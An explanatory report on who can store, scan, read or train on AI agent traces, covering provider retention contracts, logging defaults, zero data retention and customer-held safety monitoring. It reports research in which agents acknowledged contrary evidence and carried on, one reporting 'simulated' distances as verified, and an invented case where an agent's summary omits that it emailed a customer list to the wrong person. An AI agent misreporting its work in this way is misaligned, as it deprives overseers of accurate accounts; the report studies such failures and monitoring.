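# Privacy, consent and data-retention limits on analyzing AI agent traces

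## What an agent trace contains and who holds copies of it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. It uses these tools to open files, run commands and send messages, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next one. The software around the model usually records each run in an ordered log called a trace, which contains the instructions, the model's outputs, the tool calls and whatever the tools returned. Researchers also call it a trajectory or a transcript.

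Traces are the best evidence of how agents fail in real use, so engineers and safety researchers want to read them. They also often contain other people's letters, contracts and passwords, which gives the organizations that deploy agents, and the people mentioned in those letters, good reason to keep the traces private.

In this report, tool output is what a tool returns to the agent, such as a file, a web page, a database row or a screenshot. Content is the text, files and images in a trace. Metadata is data about that content, such as times, scores from automatic classifiers and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model provider is the company that runs the model the agent calls. The customer is the organization that deploys the agent under a contract with that provider.

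*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had opted to log their coding agents on public repositories. The logs contain the developers' prompts, the agents' replies, the tool calls with their return values, and token usage. More than 6,600 sessions also include the model's reasoning. In 48% of the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent handed at least one task to a helper agent, or subagent. Each subagent has its own transcript, so a single request can leave several nested records.

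### Why people read traces

An agent's final answer rarely shows where a run went wrong. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and planted faults in otherwise correct runs. In one, the agent refunded the right amount but skipped the required eligibility check, which left its reply to the customer unchanged. An AI judge given only the request and the reply necessarily flagged such runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from, because its input was identical in both cases. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 clean runs. The faults were artificial, and an agent's own mistakes come in a different mix.

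Traces can also reveal an agent's own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the runs it examined, the trace contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before any symptom appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs. In 19 of the 68, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Someone could have caught this from the trace, but not from the final report alone.

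An agent can fail a task even though the last step of its run is correct, which *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls a silent failure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations of required procedure even in runs with perfect scores on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The violation it counted most often, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, is fairly minor.

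### An invented example

The following case is invented. Aldgate Stairlifts bought motors from a supplier, Rennick, and many of them failed. Joan Pell, in Aldgate's purchasing department, asks an office AI agent to settle the dispute by email. Her contact at Rennick is Paul Marsh.

| Step | What enters the trace | Kind of data | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pell instructs the agent | "Settle with Rennick. Go up to 30% off the invoice." | Confidential | Aldgate's |
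| 2. The agent searches her inbox | The dispute emails, and a colleague's handover note that mentions his surgery | Personal, some of it about health | The colleague's; Rennick's staff's |
| 3. It opens the supply contract, a PDF | Prices, a cap on liability, signatures | Confidential, partly personal | Both companies'; the signatories' |
| 4. It queries the customer table for lifts with these motors | 212 rows of names, addresses and service notes, one reading "lives alone, stroke in 2024" | Personal, some of it about health | The customers' |
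| 5. It opens a configuration file to find a letter template | The template's location, and the password to the company's mail account | Secret | Aldgate's |
| 6. It looks up "Marsh" in the address book | Paul Marsh at Rennick, and Paula Marsh, who once asked for a quote | Personal | Both Marshes' |
| 7. It emails the offer to Paula Marsh, with the customer list attached | The message, the attachment and her address | Personal and confidential | Aldgate's, the customers' and hers |
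| 8. It reports to Pell | "I have sent Marsh our offer of 25% off." | Confidential | Aldgate's |

The report Pell sees in step 8 is accurate but incomplete. The mistake is in steps 6 and 7, and to understand it an engineer would need the two address-book entries, which are personal data. The engineer would probably also receive the password and the information about the surgery and the stroke, because they are in the same file.

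The three kinds of data call for different care. Anyone who has the trace can read Aldgate's mail until the company changes the leaked password, which it can do within minutes, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's stroke. If its contract with Rennick has a confidentiality clause, Aldgate may have no right to show Rennick's prices to a third party, even if it is willing to share its own.

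### How a trace differs from a chat

Pell typed ten words of this record. The rest came from the tools and, to a lesser extent, the model. That imbalance is typical, at least where researchers have measured it. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of traces from agents that develop research ideas, tool outputs make up 76.5% of the text and the model's reasoning another 21.4%. User messages are 0.7% of all messages. Those agents mostly searched for and read documents, so the proportions may be different in an office. But *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which analyzed real users' runs on several current models, also found that tool outputs take up the largest share of the model's context and keep growing as the run goes on. The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues gathered contain 2 million tool calls and some 229,000 prompts,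 nearly nine calls per prompt.

A chat user can decide what to disclose sentence by sentence, but an agent's user grants access to an inbox or a folder, and the agent's searches determine what ends up in the trace. Pell did not know that her colleague's note would match a search for "Rennick." The colleague, the 212 customers and the two Marshes never used the agent or accepted its terms of service.

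A single agent run can also expose a whole mailbox or code base, whereas a chat usually exposes what someone pasted into it. Claude Code on the web, for instance, clones a developer's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, according to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*.

### Where the copies go

Up to six parties may hold part of Pell's trace. One company often fills several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it supplies both Claude Code and the model behind it.

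**The user's device.** Coding agents commonly save each session locally so that the user can resume it. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's local files, as of late 2026, anything that passes through a tool is saved to a plain-text transcript on disk. If a command prints a password, the transcript will contain it, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Claude Code deletes these transcripts after 30 days by default, but keeps those from the Claude desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported having 379 MB of transcripts on his machine. He called the 30-day deletion "nasty" and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years.

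**The agent vendor** is the company that makes the agent program. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can receive everything in the trace. If it runs on Pell's laptop, the vendor may get only usage statistics, error reports and whatever she chooses to send. In May 2026 Anthropic said its operational metrics for Claude Code contained no code or file paths, and that error logs went to a separate company, Sentry. If a user ran the feedback command, Anthropic received the full conversation, including code, and kept it for five years. By default, Claude Code also sent Anthropic a site's hostname for a safety check before fetching a page, even when the model ran on another company's cloud.

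A cloud company may run the machine the agent works on, in which case the company's disks can hold files and logs. It may also run the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, in a version from late 2026, names the cloud company as the data processor (the party that handles personal data on another's behalf) for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Google Cloud. Customers of those services have to look to Amazon or Google for the retention rules.

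**The model provider.** Agents typically resend the earlier part of the run with each request, because the model needs it to choose the next step. In Claude Code, the request and response bodies contain the full conversation history, including tool results, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide. The agent would therefore send the mail password from step 5 to the provider again at steps 6, 7 and 8. What the provider keeps depends on the product and the contract. As of late 2026, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them. Anthropic by default does not keep conversation content sent through its API, except for its most capable models, where it keeps the content for 30 days. Both companies keep more when they host more of the agent. Anthropic stores the transcripts of its Managed Agents, which run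 on its infrastructure, until the customer deletes them. OpenAI does the same with the saved state of agents that customers create through its agents API.

**The external tool server.** Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server receives the arguments of each call the agent makes to it, but usually not the rest of the trace. If an outside database company hosts Aldgate's customer table, that company already has the rows and also sees the query. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that third-party tools handle data under their own policies, so a customer's agreement with the model provider does not bind the tools' operators. The email in step 7 also leaves a copy in Paula Marsh's inbox, which none of these companies can delete.

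Companies that run software at scale send records of its behavior to a logging service, often run by another firm, so that engineers can diagnose faults. Settings mostly determine what the service receives.

Deleting one copy of a trace, or masking personal data in it, leaves the other copies unchanged. Databricks' *Redact PII from traces before export* explains that masking personal data in MLflow, a tool for recording model runs, changes only the recorded trace, while the model and the tools still receive the original text.

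### What logging tools record by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how software reports on its own operation, and many monitoring products follow it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines what a span, the record of a single model request or tool call, should contain. Model names, token counts, tool names and error types are ordinary fields. Prompts, responses, system instructions, tool arguments and tool results are optional, and most of these fields carry a warning about sensitive information. Under the standard, logging software "SHOULD NOT capture them by default" but should let users opt in. For production systems where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately under its own access controls and logging only a reference to it. The conventions moved to their own repository in 2026, and TrueFoundry, an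 AI infrastructure vendor, describes content capture in the current version as still opt-in.

Claude Code follows this pattern closely. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late 2026, it does not export logs to the customer's own monitoring system until someone configures it to. The exported logs then record the length of each prompt and response but not the text. Separate switches add the prompt text, tool arguments, tool outputs and complete request bodies. Claude Code ignores these switches when they appear in a code repository's settings, so a downloaded project cannot quietly turn on content capture.

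Under these defaults, metadata alone can identify people, because the log includes the user's email address when she signs in with a Claude account. Even with tool outputs switched on, the log omits calls that end in an error and files that come back as images or PDFs. In Pell's run, the supply contract would be missing from it.

Other products have different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the company's coding agent Codex in 2026 did not export logs, and it redacted prompts once export was turned on. But the record of each tool result included a snippet of the output, so the defaults protected what the user typed better than what the agent read. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is closest to the invented example. Spencer Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, reports that Cowork's logs include full details automatically once an administrator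 has set up the export. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps a comprehensive record of model outputs and tool calls by default, according to an undated copy of its documentation, *Tracing*.

Defaults also change. An earlier version of Sentry's *Data Privacy* stated that the company's agent-monitoring tools collected only metadata unless the developer turned on the sending of personal data. The current version, as of late 2026, states that they collect prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer turns this off. Sentry's standard filters then remove email addresses, card and bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and one kind of access token. They do not remove names, street addresses or service notes, so the line about the stroke would remain.

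### Storing, scanning, human review and training

A company's "access" to traces can mean any of four acts, and a contract can allow one while ruling out another. Storing means keeping the content after the model has answered. In automated scanning, software reads the content and produces a result such as a score or an alert. In human review, a person at the provider reads it. Training uses the content to adjust a model's parameters. These acts have different consequences for the customer in step 4. A provider can delete a stored copy of her service note, but it cannot make a reviewer forget it, and removing one document's influence from a trained model is hard.

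OpenAI's documentation from late 2026 distinguishes between storing data, training on it, scanning it automatically and having people review it. The company stores ordinary business traffic for abuse monitoring but has not trained on it since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, it stores encrypted content for automated checks and excludes human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI also scans every submitted image and file for child sexual abuse material, which can happen before anything is stored, and keeps any image the classifier flags so that a person can review it. This applies even to customers with zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not otherwise store prompts and responses after answering.

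Some traces are open to human review but not used for training. After some Claude Code sessions, Anthropic asked users whether it could look at the transcript to improve the product. Under the terms of May 2026, a user who agreed uploaded the whole session. The software first redacted strings that matched known patterns of API keys and tokens (the codes that programs use to log in to services) but left the rest intact. Anthropic could keep the transcript for up to six months and could not train models on it.

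## How contracts and hosting decide who can read a trace

The customer's contract determines whether a provider may store, scan, read or train on a trace. The provider's access also depends on whose computers run the model and the agent. Aldgate could send Pell's errand to a provider that keeps copies for a month, or run it on its own hardware, in which case the provider would have no trace to read. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their terms during 2026, so the terms below are those in effect in late 2026 unless otherwise dated.

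### What providers keep by default

Companies that build their own agents usually reach the model through the provider's API, the interface that other programs use. OpenAI can store this traffic both in abuse-monitoring logs and as what it calls application state, the data that some features save in order to work. It may keep the logs beyond the usual 30 days where the law requires it or where OpenAI finds it reasonably necessary to protect its services or someone else from harm. As of November 23, 2026, OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for building agents, saves each response for at least 30 days by default. Developers can turn this off themselves, but they need OpenAI's approval to exclude content from the abuse-monitoring logs.

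Anthropic's rule for API retention is less clear. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to its developer documentation of December 4, 2026, it by default retains conversation content only for its most capable models, which it calls covered models, but that documentation also refers readers to the privacy pages for the standard policy. Both statements can be true because 30 days is a maximum, but a customer without a special agreement should plan for the full 30 days.

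Anthropic may keep some content much longer. If its classifiers flag a session as violating its usage policy, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. If it keeps both for the maximum time, it will have only the scores for the last five years. It could then see that a customer's run had been flagged as possible fraud, for example, but couldn't check the run itself. If the contract allows it, Anthropic may also anonymize an organization's data for research or statistics and keep the anonymized data for longer.

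Products with a saved history work differently because users expect to find their earlier work. Anthropic keeps an Enterprise customer's data indefinitely unless the organization sets a limit, according to Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. ChatGPT saves chats until the user deletes them or the employer's retention policy removes them, and OpenAI then has 30 days to erase them. But deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately from it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If Pell's agent had saved the customer list as a separate file, all 212 rows would remain after she deleted the conversation.

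### Who at the provider may look

ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, captured OpenAI's privacy page for business customers in July 2026. At that time, OpenAI gave access to stored API data only to specialized contractors and to authorized employees who needed it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. Someone providing engineering support could therefore read a trace that no classifier had flagged. OpenAI also reserved the right to run any business data through automated classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used," so its scanning was not necessarily limited to looking for abuse.

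Under Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, some customers receive a log entry each time an Anthropic employee views their content. The entry gives one of two reasons, a safety review or an incident affecting that customer, and names the employee's team but not the employee. It reaches the customer within two business days. Automated scans are not logged, so an empty log means that nobody at Anthropic has viewed the covered content, although software may have processed all of it.

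Customers have to ask for this log, and Anthropic decides who is eligible. It covers API traffic and Claude Code sessions but not Cowork or Enterprise chat accounts. If Pell used Cowork for her errand, Aldgate could not use the log to check whether anyone at Anthropic had read the trace.

Consumer accounts have looser terms. OpenAI lets authorized staff and outside service providers read ChatGPT content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or troubleshoot the product, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out, and it logs this access. Anthropic by default bars employees from reading consumer conversations unless the user shares one as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy, in which case designated safety staff may read them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps consumers' Claude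 chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. It can keep flagged sessions for two years, as it can for businesses.

Employers have reason to care about these consumer terms. If Pell ran the errand on a subscription she pays for herself, those terms would apply to Aldgate's prices and its customers' service notes, and Aldgate would have no contract with the provider.

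### What zero data retention discards

OpenAI must approve each customer that wants zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider discards prompts and responses after answering and so keeps no stored evidence of abuse. The customer must accept additional requirements. It also becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content.

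Anthropic approves customers for zero data retention (ZDR) through its sales team, one organization at a time, so a company's new subsidiary does not inherit the arrangement. Anthropic now calls its original ZDR contract Legacy ZDR to distinguish it from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a newer arrangement in which the customer stores the data needed for safety monitoring. Covered models are unavailable under Legacy ZDR unless Anthropic expressly authorizes them.

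Claude Code on the Enterprise plan has its own ZDR offering. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, it covers only requests made from the approved organization's accounts. A developer who signs in with a personal account or uses another organization's API key is not covered, even on a company laptop. Administrators can prevent most of these cases by forcing logins to the approved organization.

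Legacy ZDR covers storage after the response goes back to the customer. While the model is working, its computers must hold the text in memory. Because agents resend the run so far at each step, providers also cache the model's intermediate calculations for the part that repeats. Anthropic holds these calculations and cryptographic hashes in memory and deletes them soon after the cache expires. OpenAI may store the calculations in encrypted form on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours. Both companies allow caching under ZDR.

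### What still happens under zero data retention

Under ZDR, the provider's software can still read each request as it arrives. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts, according to its page for ZDR customers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, temporary permission to use those models with ZDR changes what Anthropic stores and reviews, but its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. A classifier can therefore still block a request for malware under ZDR, but linking that request to a hundred innocent-looking ones from the week before is much harder because their text is gone.

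Under the largest exception, Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session, even under Legacy ZDR. Classifiers make mistakes, and one could flag Pell's run because the agent opens a file with a password in it, then emails 212 people's details to an outsider. If a classifier flagged this as data theft, Anthropic could keep the stroke note for two years, even though Aldgate bought the contract to prevent such retention.

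OpenAI's standing exception is narrower and covers images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It also applies to the screenshots that agents send when they operate a computer through the screen. The user and everyone else at their company may never have seen the page in the screenshot.

### OpenAI's other options

OpenAI lets approved customers choose between ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring for each project. Both keep customer content out of the abuse logs, with the same exception for images and files. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves the API's storage features working, while under ZDR OpenAI ignores requests to store a response. A company would choose Modified Abuse Monitoring if it wants OpenAI to store an agent's earlier steps but doesn't want OpenAI's staff searching them for abuse. It would then have to delete the saved data itself or wait for it to expire.

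OpenAI can also withdraw part of this protection under a term called Safety Retention. It may declare particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity." It must notify the customer in writing first. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers mark as a possible violation, and people may read it. The rest of the customer's traffic stays under the original terms.

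Under both OpenAI's Safety Retention and Anthropic's two-year exception, an automated system flags suspicious content and a person may then read it. Anthropic reserves this right in advance for every ZDR customer, while OpenAI has to select a specific customer and notify it first. This requirement gives OpenAI's customers more certainty, but the notice could also alert someone who is misusing a model, and OpenAI cannot recover content it discarded beforehand. Besides Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI offers a version of ZDR that includes automated safety checks and requires the customer to provide the storage.

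Data residency, which customers sometimes confuse with these controls, determines where content is stored. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, but a customer needs approval for one of the retention controls before using a region outside the United States. OpenAI stores content in the British region but does not process it there, so it may still process and temporarily hold a British customer's trace abroad.

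### Health data under Anthropic's terms

The US law HIPAA protects patients' health information, and companies that handle this information for a clinic or an insurer sign a business associate agreement. Anthropic offers customers in this position HIPAA readiness, which it describes as an alternative to zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic may keep the data but must protect it with encryption, access controls and audit logs.

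Under HIPAA readiness, the API usually rejects a request with an error if it includes a feature that the agreement does not cover. Under Legacy ZDR, such a request usually succeeds, but the contract does not cover the data that the feature handles. A developer may learn this only by reading Anthropic's table of eligible features. The HIPAA checks are also incomplete, since the API accepts requests that use Anthropic's browser tool, which the agreement does not cover.

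Eligibility for zero data retention (ZDR) does not guarantee HIPAA coverage, or the reverse. Anthropic's basic tool for fetching web pages, for example, is eligible for ZDR but not for HIPAA coverage. According to Anthropic, a clinic whose developers run Claude Code with an API key needs ZDR before the health agreement applies to that work.

### Why agents strain zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) suits a model that answers each question separately. An agent's action at step 7 depends on what happened at step 3, so someone has to store the earlier steps. The provider can discard its copy after each request if the customer's own program stores those steps and resends them every time, but ZDR is by definition impossible if the provider stores them.

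Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes each Claude Managed Agents session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. The log is a complete trace from which someone can reconstruct the whole run, and the service depends on it. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says the company also stores the state of the sandbox, the isolated machine on which the agent runs its commands, so that a session can pause and resume. The product is therefore ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) unless the customer hosts the entire service itself.

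Other features that agents use have the same problem to different degrees. The table lists Anthropic's terms as of December 4, 2026, and OpenAI's as of November 23, 2026.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hosted by the provider | Kept until the customer deletes it; outside ZDR | Kept until the customer deletes it; outside ZDR |
| Container in which the model runs code | Kept for up to 30 days; outside ZDR | Files remain while the container is active |
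| Uploaded files | Kept until deletion or a set expiry date; outside ZDR | Kept until deletion or a set expiry date; outside ZDR |
| Batches (requests submitted together and answered later) | Kept for 29 days; outside ZDR | Kept until the customer deletes them; outside ZDR |
| External tool servers reached through the provider | Standard retention; outside ZDR | The server's operator applies its own policy |

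Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool use code execution to filter results. Because code-execution containers store data, Legacy ZDR doesn't cover those versions unless the developer turns the filtering off. A company with ZDR could update the tool and begin leaving search data with Anthropic without receiving an error.

Tools that run on the customer's own machines avoid this problem. Anthropic's shell, text editor, memory and computer-use tools are eligible for ZDR because the customer's software carries out the action and keeps the files or screenshots. If Aldgate has Legacy ZDR and runs Pell's agent from its own server, with its own connections to the mailbox and the customer table, Anthropic still receives all eight steps but discards them after each answer. Aldgate's server then holds the only lasting trace of the model's work. If the agent instead loaded the table into Anthropic's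 code-execution container to sort it, the 212 rows could stay there for 30 days.

When a company buys a finished agent, the ZDR contract may belong to the vendor, and it may not cover what the vendor itself stores. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a thread on Cursor's forum apparently from mid-2026, a customer asked how long Cursor, which makes a coding agent, kept sessions that ran in its cloud. The reply, which seems to come from Cursor's staff, said that the company's ZDR agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI stopped those providers from storing prompts and code. But Cursor itself stored the transcripts and snapshots of the virtual machines, and customers could archive sessions but not delete them.

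### What the employer can read

Limits on the provider do not apply to the customer, which may want transcripts for audits, lawsuits or investigations of its own staff. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organization retrieve records of how its employees use Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta for Enterprise customers that adds agent sessions to these records. Each session record contains prompts, responses, the content of web and external tool calls, the employee's verified email address and the time of each message.

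Anthropic stores these transcripts on its servers for the employer. It keeps transcripts of sessions on users' own machines for six years by default, or for the organization's own retention period if it has set one. Transcripts of sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud have no default limit. Claude Code deletes its copy on the laptop after 30 days by default, so an employee who can't find an old session there may wrongly assume that no transcript exists.

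The Compliance API does not capture local sessions covered by a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, and for organizations with HIPAA readiness it keeps Cowork and Claude Code transcripts for only 30 days. An employer with ZDR can still record traces with its own logging software and keep them for as long as the law allows.

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, stores messages from everyone in a conversation, including guests from outside the company, and holds them as the organization's data. Anthropic notes that deleting or editing a message in Slack does not change a transcript that already includes it. An outside guest who deletes such a message would therefore have no way to remove the copy in the transcript.

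### Models bought through a cloud company

Many businesses buy access to a model from the cloud company that already runs their other systems. The specific product they choose determines which company processes their data, even within one cloud. Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data and applies its own retention terms. Google Cloud sells both a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed version of Claude. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor.

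This division persists even where Anthropic requires retention. When the policy for covered models took effect on June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* specified that content retained on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform would stay in those companies' environments rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic's log of human access does not cover those platforms, so a customer who wants to know whether anyone has viewed the content must rely on the cloud company's own controls.

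The cloud companies' services also have features that save state. An older version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, possibly from 2024, listed conversation threads among the content that Azure stored. For some batches, Microsoft promised to store data in the chosen region but did not promise to process it there.

### Agents on the customer's own machines

Providers use "self-hosted" for several arrangements that differ in which data leaves the customer's systems. Under Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the customer's machines run the agent's commands and hold its files, while Anthropic runs the agent itself. Each tool's inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic. Aldgate could keep its whole customer database in-house this way, but every row the agent read would go to Anthropic and be stored in the session. To prevent that, Aldgate would have to make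 its own software return less data to the agent, for example only names and addresses without the service notes.

Claude Code has a similar option with the same limit. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* states that code, build files and secrets stay on the customer's infrastructure, but Anthropic stores the transcript, which can include any code the agent reads. Organizations with ZDR cannot use the option. A security team that moved the agent onto its own servers to protect its data could therefore leave more data with Anthropic than if its developers had run Claude Code on their laptops under ZDR.

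Customers can rent the machine that runs an agent's tools from another company, which then also holds some of the data. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* offers a template that runs the agent's actions in the customer's Cloudflare account and saves the sandbox's state while a session sleeps. Anthropic still runs the agent's loop and so keeps its event history.

A customer that wants to keep the lasting trace to itself has to run the agent's loop as well as its tools. It can host the whole Managed Agents service, which means it stores the transcripts and Anthropic allows Legacy ZDR. It can also build on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit that stores session files on the operator's disk, according to Anthropic's hosting guide. Both options still use Anthropic's model, and Anthropic's classifiers can still scan each request.

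### Models on the customer's own machines

If the model runs on the customer's premises, requests need not leave the customer's network. The developer then receives only what the contract obliges the customer to send, or what the software reports automatically. If the network has no outside connection, the developer receives nothing unless someone carries a copy out.

On classified government systems, the developer's engineers cannot legally read a trace without the right security clearance, even if they need the trace to fix a fault in their own model. Contracts for these systems are rarely public, so outsiders generally cannot tell whether the agency runs its own checks or who reviews the results.

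When others run an open-weight model, its developer does not receive the traces. The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer needs no contract with these users beyond a license, and often does not know who they are. If an agent built on such a model emails a customer list to the wrong person, the developer will learn of it only if somebody reports it. Many users instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. That company is then the model provider, and its terms determine what it stores and who may read it, just as OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms do for their own models.

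The customer can usually hold, scan and read its own traces in all these cases, so the next table lists who else can. It covers the model and the agent's loop, but not vendors, external tools or the people who receive the agent's emails.

| Arrangement | Who else holds content | Who else can scan it | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API, standard terms | The provider, for up to 30 days or longer in stated cases | The provider | Authorized provider staff, for stated reasons |
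| Provider's API with ZDR; the customer runs the agent | The provider, only under an exception such as flagged content | The provider, while it answers | Provider staff, only for content kept under an exception |
| Agent hosted by the provider, with or without the customer's own sandbox | The provider, until the customer deletes the session | The provider | Provider staff, as the contract allows |
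| Model service run by a cloud company, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company, under its own terms | The cloud company | Cloud company staff, as its terms allow |
| Developer's model on the customer's premises or a classified network | Nobody, unless the contract requires copies | Nobody, unless the contract provides for it | Nobody, or cleared staff of the developer |
| Open-weight model on the customer's hardware | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
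| Open-weight model rented from a hosting company | The hosting company, under its own terms | The hosting company | Hosting company staff, as its terms allow |

Aldgate's choice among these rows also affects who can find out why its offer went to Paula Marsh. If Anthropic hosts the agent, its stored session contains both address-book entries, and Aldgate can fetch the full history to see where the agent confused them. Anthropic's staff would probably never look, since an ordinary email to the wrong Marsh is unlikely to trigger a misuse classifier. If Aldgate runs the agent itself under ZDR, the only evidence is what Aldgate's own software saved. Logging tools often leave out tool outputs unless someone turns them on, so the record might show that the agent searched the address book at step 6 but not that it found two people named Marsh.

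## Safety monitoring of traces that the customer keeps

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's software can screen each request while answering it but cannot review it later. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided this was not enough for their most capable models, because some harm can be detected only by comparing many requests. Both companies now offer customer-held monitoring, in which the provider runs automated checks on traces that the customer stores, or that the provider stores encrypted under the customer's keys. These checks produce a safety signal, a short alert that gives the type of risk but not the text that triggered it.

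### Why one request reveals so little

Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is misusing a model, and that each request a monitor sees is 1.3 times likelier under misuse than under honest use. By Bayes' rule, each request then multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.3, so after *n* requests:

odds of misuse = (1 / 99,999) × 1.3ⁿ

One request raises the probability of misuse from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 77,000, which is too low to justify action. After 20 requests, it is about 1 in 530. After 40, the factor of 1.3 per request has multiplied the odds by about 36,000, and the probability is about 27%. A system that keeps no record of earlier requests starts from 1 in 100,000 every time, so its estimate never rises above about 1 in 77,000.

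This multiplication assumes that requests are independent, meaning that within each group, honest users or misusers, one request does not help to predict the next. Real requests often do help to predict the next. For example, a company's own security tester who sends one alarming request will probably send dozens, because the job is to test defenses. The later requests mostly repeat the evidence of the first, but the formula counts it again each time. If the 40 requests carried only as much information as 10 independent ones, the probability of misuse would be about 1 in 7,300. The example also overstates the evidence by making every request point toward misuse, since a real record would include some that point the other way.

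If requests were independent, a provider could keep a running score for each account without storing any text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under ZDR. The case for storing content therefore depends on requests that mean something different when read together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

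This argument is weaker for agents in one respect, because they resend the run so far with each request, and the last request therefore usually gives a classifier most of the run. Storage matters more when the evidence is spread over separate runs, helper agents or accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations, documented by Anthropic in September, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Detecting the use of stolen logins also requires a longer record, since a monitor can recognize abnormal use of an account only by comparing it with normal use.

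### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic was the first of the two to make storage compulsory. Since June 9, 2026, it has required at least 30 days' retention for its covered models, which it considers substantially more capable than earlier models and more dangerous if misused. The first were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic extended the requirement to the 5.1 versions on August 31 and the 5.2 versions on November 9.

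Under the rule, organizations with ZDR had to turn on retention for at least one workspace, a separate area within their account, to use a covered model. Their other workspaces could keep ZDR. On Microsoft Foundry, they needed a separate Azure subscription. Anthropic justified the rule by citing two kinds of misuse. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work, and an espionage or extortion campaign may become recognizable only across many requests.

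By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, but only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the content after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys.

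### What customers objected to

These limits did not help customers whose problem was that Anthropic held the data at all. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that gives its data to another vendor has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many customers must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they wanted any human reviewers to be their own staff. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026) reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did an evaluator that did not want to expose its private test questions.

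According to the same article, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it expected the rule to "be unpopular" with customers used to zero retention, and that it might lose business to rivals without one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the risk report appeared on August 14 and raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic therefore had a stronger safety reason for monitoring than in February, and a commercial reason to find another way of doing it.

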